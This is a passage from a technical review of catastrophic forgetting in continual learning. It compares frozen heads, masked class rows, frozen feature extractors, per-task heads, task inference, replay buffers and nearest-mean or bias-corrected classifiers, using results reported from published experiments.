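With 200 stored images on Split CIFAR-100, the network predicted a class from the same task as the true class for only 42.8% of test images. Its overall accuracy was 41.7%, so about 97% of those predictions were also the correct class. When Larue gave the network the task identity, its accuracy was 85.5%.

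All the rows have the same length and spacing, so the head itself can't bias predictions toward recent tasks. The errors must come from the positions of the features. Larue estimated the position of each class average in the final feature space and compared it with the class's corner. The mean squared distance was 1.61, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.2, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is a right angle. The estimates for old classes were carried forward from one task to the next by a linear map, so the true misalignment may be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller to change the conclusion.

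By contrast, the network assigned almost all images in the replay memory to the right task, because it had trained on them repeatedly. Checking the alignment of head and features on these images would therefore not have revealed any problem.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning*, measured the same misalignment in networks with trained heads. Over up to 30 tasks, class averages moved away from their rows under all four training methods. With ordinary training, the head adapted to the new classes and no longer lined up with the old averages. With elastic weight consolidation, the head kept an old orientation that no longer matched the features. Alignment held up better under the other two methods, which, according to Li and colleagues, let the head adjust to the features. These results support the explanation but don't test it directly,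 because none of the four methods froze the head completely and all of them also affect the body.

### Freezing only the rows of old classes

Lesort and colleagues tested two ways to protect old rows, both on a frozen pretrained body. In single masking, an example updates only the row of its own class. In group masking, each batch updates only the rows of the classes it contains. Neither method requires task labels. Both prevent training on new classes from overwriting the rows of absent classes, but they can't keep a new row from scoring too high on old inputs. In the three-class example, freezing the old rows delayed the error by only one step.

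Masking helped when each task brought new classes, and single masking helped more than group masking. When the classes stayed the same but their images changed, group masking had no effect because every task contained every class, and single masking made the results somewhat worse.

Lesort and colleagues also compared masking on the ordinary linear head, a head with normalised rows (which ignores the length of w_i), and a cosine head (which ignores the length of the features too). On sequences of new classes, the two normalised heads were the best of the gradient-trained heads without masking, and the cosine head with single masking beat every other combination of head and masking.

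The ranking changed when the data were shuffled. These are accuracies on Core50, which has video images of 50 household objects, after training on all the data in random order:

| Head | Ordinary updates | Single masking |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 76.3% | 27.3% |
| Normalised rows | 77.0% | 31.2% |
| Cosine | 53.9% | 63.4% |

The masked linear head's results had a standard deviation of 28 points over eight runs, so the 27.3% doesn't describe a typical run. Masking still clearly hurt the linear head, and the update rule suggests why. Single masking removes every update that would lower a class's score on other classes' examples, so each row only moves towards examples of its own class. The row ends up pointing roughly towards the class average, with a length that depends on how training happened to go. A linear head then predicts the classes with the longest rows too often.

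A cosine head does not use vector length, so it behaves much like a nearest-mean classifier. This fits the results of Lesort and colleagues well. When they trained on subsets of 100 to 1,000 images, the masked cosine head was always within two percentage points of an actual nearest-mean classifier (both reached 56.5% with 500 images). With all the data, the nearest-mean classifier was ahead, at 71.5%.

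Masking therefore protects old rows by removing the comparison between classes that ordinary training relies on. This is worthwhile only when the old classes are missing from the training data.

In a final experiment, Lesort and colleagues trained the body as well as the head. They taught a ResNet the five tasks of CIFAR-10 with replay, using normalised rows, and varied how often old images appeared. Group masking raised the final accuracy, most of all when replay was rare. However, the conditions favoured group masking, with a memory of 2,000 images per class (40% of the training set) and batches of only eight images. Even if all ten classes were equally common, a given class would be missing from 43% of such batches. In a batch of 128, every class would nearly always be present, so group masking would have almost no effect.

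### Freezing the body and training the head

Freezing the body eliminates feature drift. In *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification*, Casciotti and Mesaros (2026) found that this worked better than any other method they tried. They concluded that forgetting "mainly happens in the classifier head", but their experiment supports almost the opposite conclusion.

The experiments used ten-second clips from two collections, AudioSet and FSD50K, and kept the 50 most common sounds in each. A convolutional network learned 30 of the sounds first and then the other 20 in four groups of five, without access to earlier data. A clip can contain several sounds, so the head had a separate yes-or-no output for each sound and gained new outputs with each group.

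One version froze all the convolutional layers and batch normalisation after the first task. Others ranked the convolution kernels (the small filters that make up each layer) by importance and protected 12.5% to 100% of them from further changes. Another used distillation. The table shows results for randomly ordered classes, in points of mean average precision. Intransigence is how far accuracy on a new task falls below that of a network trained on all tasks together.

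| Version | AudioSet, backward transfer | AudioSet, intransigence | FSD50K, backward transfer | FSD50K, intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body frozen | −0.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 7.9 |
| Distillation | −3.5 | 6.9 | −6.8 | 13.4 |
| All kernels protected | −13.8 | 19.7 | −13.3 | 21.6 |
| 12.5% of kernels protected | −17.2 | 24.7 | −21.8 | 31.7 |

The frozen features served the new sounds well, and Casciotti and Mesaros conclude from this that the body can't be the problem. But, as with the freezing test of Ramasesh and colleagues, the result shows only that the body didn't need to change. It doesn't show how changing the body affects performance on the old sounds.

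The head could forget very little in this design. The loss covered only the classes of the current task, and each output had its own yes-or-no loss, so the head's rows for old sounds received no gradient unless the code did something else. High scores for new sounds couldn't hurt the results on old ones either, because average precision ranks the clips for each sound separately, by that sound's own score. A high score for "siren" doesn't affect the ranking for "dog". With a frozen body and unchanged old rows, backward transfer should be zero. It was −0.5, and the small difference could come from weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, or from some other detail of training.

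The losses of 13 points and more must then come from the body. The version with all kernels protected gives the best evidence of where in the body they arise. If the protection was complete, its convolution weights were as fixed as those of the frozen body, and the main difference was that batch normalisation could still change. That difference added 13.3 points of forgetting on AudioSet, and freeing most of the kernels as well added only another 3.4. Batch normalisation statistics that follow the new sounds would distort the features of the old ones, as in the earlier numerical example, even if the head did not change.

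The intransigence results support the same conclusion. A network that can adjust its head and its batch normalisation should learn new sounds at least as well as one that can adjust only its head, but it fell short by 19.7 points, compared with 5.5 for the head-only network. So something went wrong in training the less frozen versions, and part of their forgetting may be a side effect of that problem. Freezing batch normalisation alone, or retraining the head on the final features with old clips, would settle the question, but Casciotti and Mesaros report neither experiment.

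A frozen body does not protect the head in general. In a single-head network with a softmax over all classes, training on new classes still overwrites the head's rows for old classes, and the new classes compete with the old ones. *STABLE* (2026) compares three methods that adapt a largely frozen pretrained network, each with its original linear head and with a variant of the nearest-mean classifier. On 100 tasks from ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the method L2P scored 34.4% with its linear head and 68.6% with the nearest-mean variant, and the other two methods gained about 43 and 34 points. On 50 tasks from CIFAR-100, L2P rose from 63.7% to 85.3%. These methods don't keep the features completely fixed, but the gap shows that a trained head can lose a lot of accuracy even when the features remain good.

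### What a frozen body costs

A frozen body gives new tasks only the features it already has. If those features are nearly the same for two new classes, no head will separate them. *CIFNet* (2025), which uses a frozen pretrained body, lists two benefits: old classes keep their positions, and each image has to pass through the body only once because the head can reuse the saved features. It also notes that the pretraining must have produced features that suit all later classes, and that performance may suffer if the new data are very different.

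How much this matters depends mostly on what the body learned before the freeze. The sound network had learned 30 of its 50 classes by then, all from the same collection as the other 20, and still fell 5.5 to 7.9 points short of joint training on new tasks. Lesort and colleagues had to drop CIFAR-100 from their class-incremental experiments because a frozen body pretrained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hadn't learned enough to distinguish CIFAR-100's 100 classes accurately.

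A comparison in *Neural Collapse Terminus* suggests that freezing the body early can greatly reduce accuracy. ALICE, a few-shot method that freezes its body after the first stage, finished at 54.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the first stage contained 60 classes with full data. In a harder test, where later stages mixed large, unbalanced and very small sets of images, ALICE finished between 11% and 13% in all eight runs, while Yang and colleagues' own method, which could also train its body, finished between 50% and 59%. They suggest that ALICE failed because of its frozen body. The methods differ in other respects, so the whole gap can't be attributed to freezing, but protecting the body helps little if it never becomes good.

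A forgetting score doesn't include this cost, so the table lists the cost of each intervention next to what it prevents.

| What stays fixed | What this prevents | What can still cause forgetting | Cost or limit | Most informative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole head | Changes to any class row, and differences in row length if the rows are equal | Feature drift, which may increase because the body must do all the adapting | Needs rows for future classes, and usually distillation or replay | Wang and colleagues: 48.9% in full, 20.0% without distillation |
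| Rows of old classes | Overwriting of those rows | New rows that score too high on old inputs, and feature drift if the body trains | No help when known classes change, and single masking can do serious harm on shuffled data | Lesort and colleagues: 76.3% without masking and 27.3% with it, on shuffled Core50 |
| The body | Feature drift, including changes in batch normalisation if that is frozen too | Overwriting and competition in a trained single head | New tasks must make do with old features | Casciotti and Mesaros: backward transfer of −0.5, against −13.8 with only the kernels protected |

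## Does giving each task its own head reduce forgetting?

Freezing the rows of old classes stops later training from overwriting them, but the rows of new classes can still outscore them on old images. Giving each task its own head solves both problems if the task is known at test time. If it isn't, the network again has to compare old classes with new ones. The body can also still drift, even with separate heads.

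### How separate heads work

With one head per task, the softmax for an example from task t covers only that task's classes, C_t:

L = −log [exp(s_y) / Σ_{c∈C_t} exp(s_c)]

Classes from other tasks don't appear in this loss, so their rows receive no gradient and they add nothing to the error signal that reaches the body. This removes the terms that, in Masip and colleagues' derivation, let competition in a shared head damage the encoding of old classes.

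The earlier three-class example can be split into two heads. Task 1's head has rows A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 2), and task 2's head has row C and a new row D, both starting at (0, 0). Task 2 needs D because a softmax over C alone would always give C a probability of 1, so the head would learn nothing. Training again repeats one example of C with features (1, 1). After three steps, row C is (0.70, 0.70), row D is (−0.70, −0.70), and A and B haven't changed. The old A-example still scores 2.00 for A and 0.40 for B, so the first head labels it correctly. Its score for C is 0.84, compared with 1.90 in the shared head and 2.39 when only rows A and B were fixed. Row C grows less here because its only competitor, D, started with the same weights.

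Lesort and colleagues point out that their masking of absent classes resembles this update, since it also trains only some of the rows. But their networks still chose among all the classes at test time, without a task label.

Even when each task has its own head, later training can change the shared layers so much that an old head no longer fits the features they produce. This mismatch alone caused severe forgetting in the split CIFAR-10 networks that Ramasesh and colleagues studied.

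Separate heads can also make the new task harder to learn. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) compares separate heads with a single head on two tasks made from handwritten digits. Separate heads preserved performance on the first task better at every network width tested. But as the network became narrower relative to the number of training examples, error on the second task rose well above its baseline with separate heads, while it stayed close to the baseline with a single head.

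### The same methods with and without the task's name

Van de Ven and colleagues ran the same methods in both settings on Split CIFAR-100, with similar networks and training. The network had five convolutional layers, which they pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then froze, followed by two trainable layers and the head. So only the two trainable layers could cause feature drift. These are the final accuracies over all ten tasks:

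| Training | Task named, separate heads | Task not named, single head |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 61.4% | 7.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.3% | 8.2% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 78.6% | 25.6% |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 76.4% | 37.6% |
| All tasks together | 78.8% | 49.8% |

The 7.7% is about what a network would score if it got 77% of the last task right and everything else wrong. Elastic weight consolidation did hardly any better when it wasn't given the task's name, but came within 2.5 points of training on all the tasks together when it was.

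Forgetting explains only part of the difference between the columns. Joint training, which uses all tasks together rather than in sequence, still loses 29 points of accuracy when the network has to choose among 100 classes instead of ten. Comparing each method with joint training in the same column is therefore more informative. Ordinary sequential training falls 17 points short of joint training when the task is named and 42 points short when it isn't.

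*Continual Learning for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) also reports that networks for sequential data, such as speech, kept most of their knowledge when each task had its own head, even under ordinary training. The paper recommends this design only where tasks are easy to tell apart, and warns against generalizing about a method from tests that supply task labels.

Both the head and the question change between the two columns, so the table can't show how much each contributes. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) notes that separate heads are only one way to use the task's name. A network can also use it in its hidden layers, for instance to switch units on and off.

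### The objection that the test is too easy

Farquhar and Gal (2018) argue in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* that multi-head tests make methods look better than they are. Suppose a network has learned the digits in pairs, starting with 0 and 1, and is then shown a 1. With a single head, it may answer 7, which it learned more recently. With separate heads, it only has to choose between 0 and 1, so it can be right even if it would have failed completely with all the digits available.

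One experiment on Split MNIST compared two methods that penalise changes to important weights (elastic weight consolidation and variational continual learning) with one that replays images from a generative model. With a single head shared by all tasks, the two penalty methods forgot every task except the latest, while generative replay was nearly perfect. All three methods succeeded when each task had its own head.

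In their most useful experiment, they trained a single head on all the digits in the usual way, but at test time ignored the scores for digits outside the correct task. All the methods succeeded again. On this dataset, naming the task at test time was enough to hide the failure, even without separate heads during training. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, so this may not hold for photographs. Van de Ven and colleagues' comparison doesn't include the same test, so we can't tell from it how much separate heads contributed to the results on Split CIFAR-100.

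Farquhar and Gal add that if the task is always known, one could usually avoid the problem altogether by training a separate classifier for each task. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the derivation of methods that treat the old weights as prior knowledge for the next task assumes one set of weights describes one function throughout, whereas a multi-head network learns several functions that share some of their weights.

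The usual reply is that the task is known in some applications. In an example from van de Ven and colleagues, a person learning several musical instruments always knows which one they are holding. Farquhar and Gal accept that such cases exist and ask researchers to state prominently that they assume the task is known.

Van de Ven and colleagues also think that these tests often set too low a standard. They divided the same number of parameters among ten small networks, one per task, which can't forget because they share no trainable parameters. These networks scored 76.8%, slightly more than elastic weight consolidation or replay with separate heads. Learning without Forgetting did better, at 78.6%. A shared body is worthwhile in this setting only if learning one task improves performance on others or if sharing saves computation, so low forgetting alone isn't enough to justify one.

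### When the network has to infer the task

If nobody names the task, a multi-head network has to work out which head to trust. The probability of class j in task t then splits into two factors, much as accuracy did in Larue's analysis:

P(class j | x) = P(task t | x) × P(class j | x, task t)

Suppose a network picks the right class 90% of the time when given the task, and identifies the task correctly 60% of the time. Its accuracy without being given the task is roughly 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. Perfect heads would raise this only to 60%, but identifying the task correctly 80% of the time would raise it to 72%.

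The product of the two accuracies only approximates the overall accuracy, because images whose task is easy to identify also tend to be easy to classify. For Larue's network, the product is 36.6%, but the actual accuracy was 41.7%.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022) express this split in terms of cross-entropy in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*. The logarithm turns the product of the two probabilities into a sum, so if the loss for identifying the task is at most δ and the loss within the task is at most ε, the total loss is at most δ + ε. The total loss can be small only if both parts are small. They also prove that identifying the task is closely tied to out-of-distribution detection, the recognition of inputs unlike those a model was trained on. If each head reliably detects images from outside its own task, the only head that doesn't reject a given image will be the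 one for that image's task.

Ordinary heads aren't trained to do this. The simplest approach is to pick the class with the highest score across all heads, but training doesn't make those scores comparable. In the example above, if the old rows shrank to A = (0.5, 0) and B = (0, 0.5), the old A-example would score 0.50 for A and 0.10 for B, so the first head would still classify it correctly. But it would score 0.84 for C, so the network as a whole would label it C.

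Kim and Xiao's team measured how much this hurts performance using HAT, a method that gives each task its own head and learns which hidden units the task needs. Later training can't change the weights between those units, so HAT also prevents most feature drift. The team then replaced HAT's ordinary training within each task with CSI, a method for detecting unfamiliar images that uses rotated copies of the training images as examples of unfamiliar ones. The table shows results for ten CIFAR-100 tasks. The last column is the second divided by the first, which roughly estimates how often the network identified the task.

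| Method | Task named | Task not named | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 84.0% | 41.1% | 49% |
| HAT with CSI | 92.0% | 63.3% | 69% |
| DER++ (replay, single head) | 84.0% | 53.7% | 64% |

HAT almost completely prevented forgetting when the task was named, but it lost more than half of its accuracy when the task wasn't named. DER++ had the same average accuracy as HAT with the task named, though this varied a lot between runs, and it was 12.6 points better than HAT without the task name. So protecting old tasks wasn't enough to distinguish them from new ones.

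CSI improved both the accuracy within tasks and the ratio of total accuracy to it, but mostly the ratio. If the ratio had stayed at 49%, raising the accuracy within tasks to 92.0% would have brought total accuracy to only about 45%. Mismatched scales between heads seem to be a smaller problem. When Kim and colleagues used stored examples to find the best scale and shift for each head's scores, total accuracy rose from 63.3% to 65.2%.

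### Heads that learn to reject other tasks

Kim, Ke and Liu (2022), in *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay*, directly trained the heads to reject unfamiliar images. Their method, MORE, keeps a pretrained image network fixed and trains small added modules, which it protects with HAT's masks. Each task's head has one extra class for unfamiliar images. When the model trains on a new task, stored images from earlier tasks serve as examples of this class.

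The first heads train before most other tasks arrive, so their training data includes few examples of what to reject. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, MORE therefore retrains each old head after every new task, keeping the features fixed and using the new images as unfamiliar examples. At test time, it drops the extra class and multiplies each head's probabilities by a factor that is larger when the image's features are close to one of that task's classes. It then predicts the class with the highest result.

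| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 62.3% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| DER++ | 69.7% | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| MORE | 70.2% | 70.5% | 63.1% |

All three methods started from the same network, pretrained without ImageNet classes similar to those in the tests. MORE clearly beat HAT, but it also used stored images and the distance factor, which HAT didn't, so the extra class can't explain the whole difference. MORE's lead over DER++ on CIFAR-100 was within the variation between runs. The lead was larger with half as many stored images, when MORE scored 71.7% on ten CIFAR-100 tasks and DER++ fell to 64.9%.

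A later method, TPL, changes the question each head answers. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, object that an image can look familiar to one task and still be more typical of another. They compare two densities instead:

S_t(x) = log [p_t(x) / p_other(x)]

Here p_t is the distribution of task t's features, and p_other is the distribution of features from all the other tasks, which TPL estimates from stored examples. In the paper's example, inputs from task t follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and inputs from other tasks have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. An input of 0 is the most typical for task t, yet it is ten times as likely under the other tasks. An input of 1 is less typical of task t but almost impossible under the others. A detector that uses only p_t would wrongly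 rank the input of 0 as more likely than the input of 1 to come from task t.

TPL combines this ratio with the head's scores and trains each head with an extra class for stored images from earlier tasks. Lin and colleagues report that TPL clearly outperformed earlier methods and showed almost no forgetting with a pretrained network. *Hierarchical Decomposition of Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (2023) applies the same split between task and class to pretrained networks that learn a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, for each task.

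MORE and TPL both train new heads on some images from old tasks, and MORE also trains old heads on images from new tasks, so neither method fully isolates its heads. Their results support using separate heads that are also trained on other tasks' data. This differs from protecting old rows only by not updating them.

### Classes that never train together

Task inference can only use differences between tasks that the network's features represent. If task 1 is to tell red circles from blue circles and task 2 is to tell red squares from blue squares, colour is enough for both. A network could remember both tasks perfectly without learning to represent shape, and no choice of heads would then separate a red circle from a red square.

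Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, measured how much this matters. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 with a softmax over either all classes seen so far or only the classes of each example's own task, as with separate heads. They then froze the body and retrained the head on all classes together, so any difference had to come from the features.

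| Stored images | Tasks | Softmax over all classes | Softmax within each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 66.8% | 56.6% |
| All | 20 | 67.0% | 51.8% |
| 20 per class | 10 | 40.6% | 34.8% |
| 5 per class | 10 | 19.1% | 20.1% |

Forgetting can't explain the gap when all earlier images are available. Training only within tasks lowered scores by 10 points with ten tasks and by 15 with twenty, where each task had fewer classes to compare. The gap was smaller with 20 stored images per class and disappeared with five. With five, both versions scored far below their full-data results, so the shortage of old images did more harm than the missing comparisons between tasks.

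Hess and colleagues' 2026 work on co-observation, described earlier, shows a similar accuracy gap even when every stage contains every class. On CIFAR-100 split into four random parts, a linear probe scored 64.6% on the ordinary sequential network, 70.4% on the ensemble of saved copies and 74.3% on the network trained on all the data so far. Preventing forgetting therefore recovered about six points, and training on the data together added another four.

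Hess and colleagues also rebuilt the ensemble from networks trained with Learning without Forgetting, which did not close the gap. This addresses the possible objection that each saved copy came from a network that had already forgotten something, and so learned the next part less well. Because the parts were random, their experiment doesn't directly measure how well a network separates classes it has never seen together. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues come closer to measuring this, and they find a larger gap. Together, these results suggest that even with fully isolated heads and a body fully protected from forgetting, a network would still perform worse than one trained jointly if its body had to learn features from separate tasks.

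This limit is weaker if the body already has good features. Van de Ven and colleagues also tested a classifier that trains a separate generative model for each class and picks the class whose model best fits the image. Without being told the task, it scored 46.8% on Split CIFAR-100, three points below joint training, even though each model trained only on images of its own class. It used more parameters than the ordinary network and relied on the frozen convolutional layers. Still, the result shows that separately trained classes can be compared at test time if their scores have the same meaning and the features distinguish them.

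### Less forgetting or an easier question?

Separate heads reduce forgetting when later tasks would otherwise overwrite the output weights for earlier tasks or damage the features through competition in a shared head. To measure that benefit, one can train one network with a single head and another with separate heads, then tell both which task they are being tested on. If they do equally well, as in Farquhar and Gal's digit experiments, the separate heads have only made the test easier by limiting the possible answers to one task's classes.

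The usual forgetting score can hide this difference. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found average forgetting of 28.8 points by this score for a single-head network trained on ten tasks with 20 stored images per class. They then repeatedly tested the network on the classes from the first k tasks, letting it choose only among those classes, and average forgetting was 0.4 points. Most of the apparent loss came from adding more possible answers, though the second measure can miss a loss on one task if another improves.

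Low forgetting doesn't make a multi-head network accurate when the task is unknown, either. In the experiments with MORE, HAT lost less accuracy on old tasks than MORE did, but its final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 8 to 14 points lower. Separate heads are a sensible choice when the task is always known, as long as something also limits drift in the body. When the task is unknown, they help only if the network can identify it, and the best results here came from methods that gave up some of the isolation between tasks to do so.

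## Can a damaged head be protected by replay or repaired afterwards?

A network with one ordinary head can also keep its old accuracy by replaying stored examples while it learns new tasks, or by having its head corrected after training. Both methods need information about the old classes, which usually comes from a small buffer of stored images. The network trains on these few images repeatedly, so they may not represent the rest of the old data well.

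### How much replay the body and the head need

Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the size of the replay buffer from nothing to all of the old data, and measured both shallow and deep forgetting. They split CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the bird photographs of CUB-200 into ten tasks each. A ResNet-18 learned CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet from scratch. A vision transformer and a ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet, learned CIFAR-100 and CUB-200. Every batch contained equal numbers of examples from each task, so the old classes stayed common in training even when the buffer held only a few of their images.

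In single-head networks, a small replay buffer prevented most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting fell much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. The gap also appeared with three other methods that use stored examples. It was much smaller in multi-head networks.

Exact figures are available for a variant with a narrower network. CIFAR-100 had four tasks of 25 classes, the buffer held 5% of the old data, and an extra layer squeezed the features down to ten numbers before they reached the head:

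| Setting | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental, single head | 52.3 points | 26.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Domain-incremental, single head | 46.4 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
| Task-incremental, multi-head | 18.5 | 14.9 | 3.6 |

Deep forgetting of 26 or 35 points is substantial, but ten features for 100 classes leave little room for old information. The small multi-head gap is consistent with competition between tasks causing much of the damage to a shared head.

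The measurement may exaggerate the class-incremental gap. The network's test had 25 possible classes at first and 100 by the end, while the paper's description suggests that the probe's test may have had all 100 throughout. This can't explain the domain-incremental gap, because the number of classes never changes there.

The probe also trained on all the old data, while the head had trained on only 5% of it since the old tasks ended. The gap therefore doesn't show that a better training rule could match the probe with the same buffer.

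### Why stored examples mislead the head

Lanzillotta and colleagues start their explanation with neural collapse, in which the features of each class's training images converge on their average. A 5% buffer holds 25 of the 500 training images in each CIFAR-100 class. A network trained repeatedly on the same 25 apple images can give them all nearly the same features, and the collapse was stronger with smaller buffers. The features of apple images outside the buffer remain more spread out.

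Many different heads can then fit the stored images equally well. Suppose stored cats have the features (1, 0) and stored dogs (−1, 0), and the head predicts "cat" when a·x₁ + b·x₂ is above zero. Any head with a positive a classifies them all correctly, whatever b is, and training on these images never changes b because x₂ is always zero. But suppose other cats and dogs have the same x₁ as the stored ones and range from −2 to 2 on x₂. A head with a = 1 and b = 0 still classifies them all correctly, while one with a = b = 1 mistakes a cat at (1, −2) for a dog and a dog at (−1, 2) for a cat.

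Complete neural collapse would leave less freedom than this, because the class rows would line up with the averages of the training features (b = 0 in the example). Errors in the head would then arise because the buffer gives the wrong averages or doesn't capture the directions in which the old classes vary.

Lanzillotta and colleagues found that class averages computed from the buffer lay further from the centre of all the classes than the true averages did. They also found that the buffer gave a poor estimate of each class's covariance matrix, which describes how much the class's features vary in every direction. A matrix estimated from 25 images of a class can cover at most 24 directions, while ResNet-18 produces 512 features.

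To see how much each error matters, they used linear discriminant analysis on the Tiny ImageNet features. This classifier assigns features z to the class c with the smallest

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the class average and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. Σ⁻¹ makes a difference count for less in directions where images vary a lot. (The paper's formula picks the largest value, which must be a misprint.)

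They began with averages and covariance from all the data, then replaced them step by step. Treating every direction equally by ignoring the covariance sharply reduced accuracy. Also using the buffer's averages reduced it further. When both the averages and the covariance came from the buffer, the classifier did worse than the network's own head. So the features contained enough information for a good linear classifier, but the buffer didn't contain enough to build this one.

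*Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) summarizes earlier research that supports this account. That research found that features and gradients computed from stored examples concentrate in a few dominant directions, and so carry much less information than the original data.

### What the theory guarantees

Lanzillotta and colleagues also tried to prove that replay protects the features. They measured how separable two classes are with a signal-to-noise ratio:

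SNR(c, c′) = ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖² / Tr(Σ_c + Σ_c′)

The numerator is the squared distance between the class averages. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the variances of all the features. If two classes average (3, 0) and (0, 3) and every feature has a variance of 1 in each class, the ratio is 18/4 = 4.5. If training moves the averages to (1, 0) and (0, 1) without changing the variances, the ratio falls to 2/4 = 0.5. The ratio is a conservative measure because it counts variation in directions that a linear classifier could ignore.

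Without replay, the theory treats an old class like one the network has never seen. The class's average has no component left in the directions the current head uses, and weight decay then multiplies the rest by 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. The ratio eventually falls to zero.

Reaching the limit may take a long time. With the settings used for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001), weight decay shortens the average by one part in 100,000 per step. A task lasts about 15,600 steps, so weight decay would remove at most 14% of the average's length during one task. The limit is therefore a poor guide to how much a network forgets in a normal run.

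With replay, the theory assumes that the features of an old class follow a mixture. A share π of them behaves like fully collapsed training data and the rest like data from an unseen class. The share grows with the buffer. In the limit of long training, the ratio is then of the order

π²/(1 − π)²

which is above zero for any non-empty buffer. But it can still be very small. If π were 0.05, this expression would be about 0.003.

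The result also requires complete neural collapse and equal numbers of examples from every task in each batch. The mixture assumption largely builds in the conclusion, because old classes can hardly become inseparable if some share of their images is assumed to stay well separated. The derivation uses the variance formula for a weighted sum of two variables instead of the one for a mixture. Correcting this changes the expression but still leaves it above zero. The experiments give better evidence that small buffers protect the features than the theorem does.

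### Replacing the trained head with class averages

If the trained rows are unreliable, one can discard them and classify by class averages. Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, used this to study a temporary form of forgetting. When a network starts a new task, its accuracy on old tasks often drops steeply and then partly recovers. They measured this stability gap for old task i during new task t as

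[A(t−1, i) − lowest accuracy on task i during task t] / A(t−1, i)

where A(t−1, i) is the accuracy just before the new task. If accuracy starts at 80%, drops to 30% and ends at 60%, the stability gap is 50/80, or 62.5%, although the lasting loss is only 20 points.

They trained a ResNet-18 with replay from a memory of 2,000 images, then classified the same features in three ways. One used the trained linear head. The second was a nearest-mean classifier, which picks the class whose average feature vector μ_c is closest. It computed the averages of old classes from the stored images. The third computed them from all the training images of every class so far:

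| Dataset and number of tasks | Measure | Linear head | Means from stored images | Means from all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 | Final accuracy | 25.5% | 35.2% | 38.8% |
| | Stability gap | 54.0% | 23.9% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | Final accuracy | 21.0% | 31.1% | 36.1% |
| | Stability gap | 63.0% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet-100, 5 | Final accuracy | 40.5% | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| | Stability gap | 61.6% | 29.9% | 28.8% |
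| ImageNet-100, 10 | Final accuracy | 32.4% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
| | Stability gap | 49.2% | 20.0% | 12.1% |

Łapacz and colleagues attribute the difference between the linear head and the last column to the head, but the classifier in the last column had far more data. In the last of five CIFAR-100 tasks, it used 500 images for each old class, while the memory held 25 per class. The comparison with stored images is fairer, and it still shows a gain of nearly ten points from the same features and memory.

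A nearest-mean classifier is itself a linear head. Since ‖z − μ_c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2μ_c · z + ‖μ_c‖², and the first term is the same for every class, choosing the nearest mean is the same as choosing the highest score with

w_c = μ_c and b_c = −½‖μ_c‖²

So a better linear head existed, but training didn't find it. Recomputing the averages from the stored images whenever the body changes also keeps them current as the features drift.

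Part of the gain may come from correcting an imbalance that the training could have avoided. Łapacz and colleagues note that the new task had many more images than the memory, which biases the head towards recent classes. Lanzillotta and colleagues balanced their batches, so their heads had less of this bias to correct.

Results with SS-IL, a method that puts old and new classes in separate softmaxes, support this interpretation. Its linear head and the nearest-mean classifier had similar accuracy, at 31.8% and 31.1% on ten-task CIFAR-100 and 46.1% and 46.5% on ten-task ImageNet-100. The nearest-mean classifier still reduced the stability gap, from 36.1% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 21.5% to 9.2% on ImageNet-100. With Learning without Forgetting, which keeps the ordinary competition between classes, the nearest-mean classifier raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 21.6% to 31.0%.

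However, recency bias can't be the whole problem, because the linear head also did worse when Łapacz and colleagues named the task at test time, which prevents confusion between tasks.

Measuring accuracy only at the end of each epoch may have missed shorter drops. The body can't account for all of the remaining stability gap, since adding new classes makes the test harder for any classifier.

Training the new head alone for a few epochs before training the whole network did not help. This had reduced forgetting in experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues, but their networks had separate heads, so old and new classes didn't compete at test time.

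### Correcting the scores or the rows

Two older remedies keep the trained head and reduce its preference for new classes. Yue Wu and colleagues introduced bias correction in *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019). It leaves the scores of old classes alone and changes the score s_k of every new class to

s′_k = α s_k + β

They fit the two numbers α and β on a small balanced set of old and new images held out from the main training, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

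Weight alignment, from Bowen Zhao and colleagues' *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (2020), needs no extra images. It shortens the rows of new classes so that their average length matches that of the old ones:

w′_k = γ w_k, with γ = (average length of old rows) / (average length of new rows)

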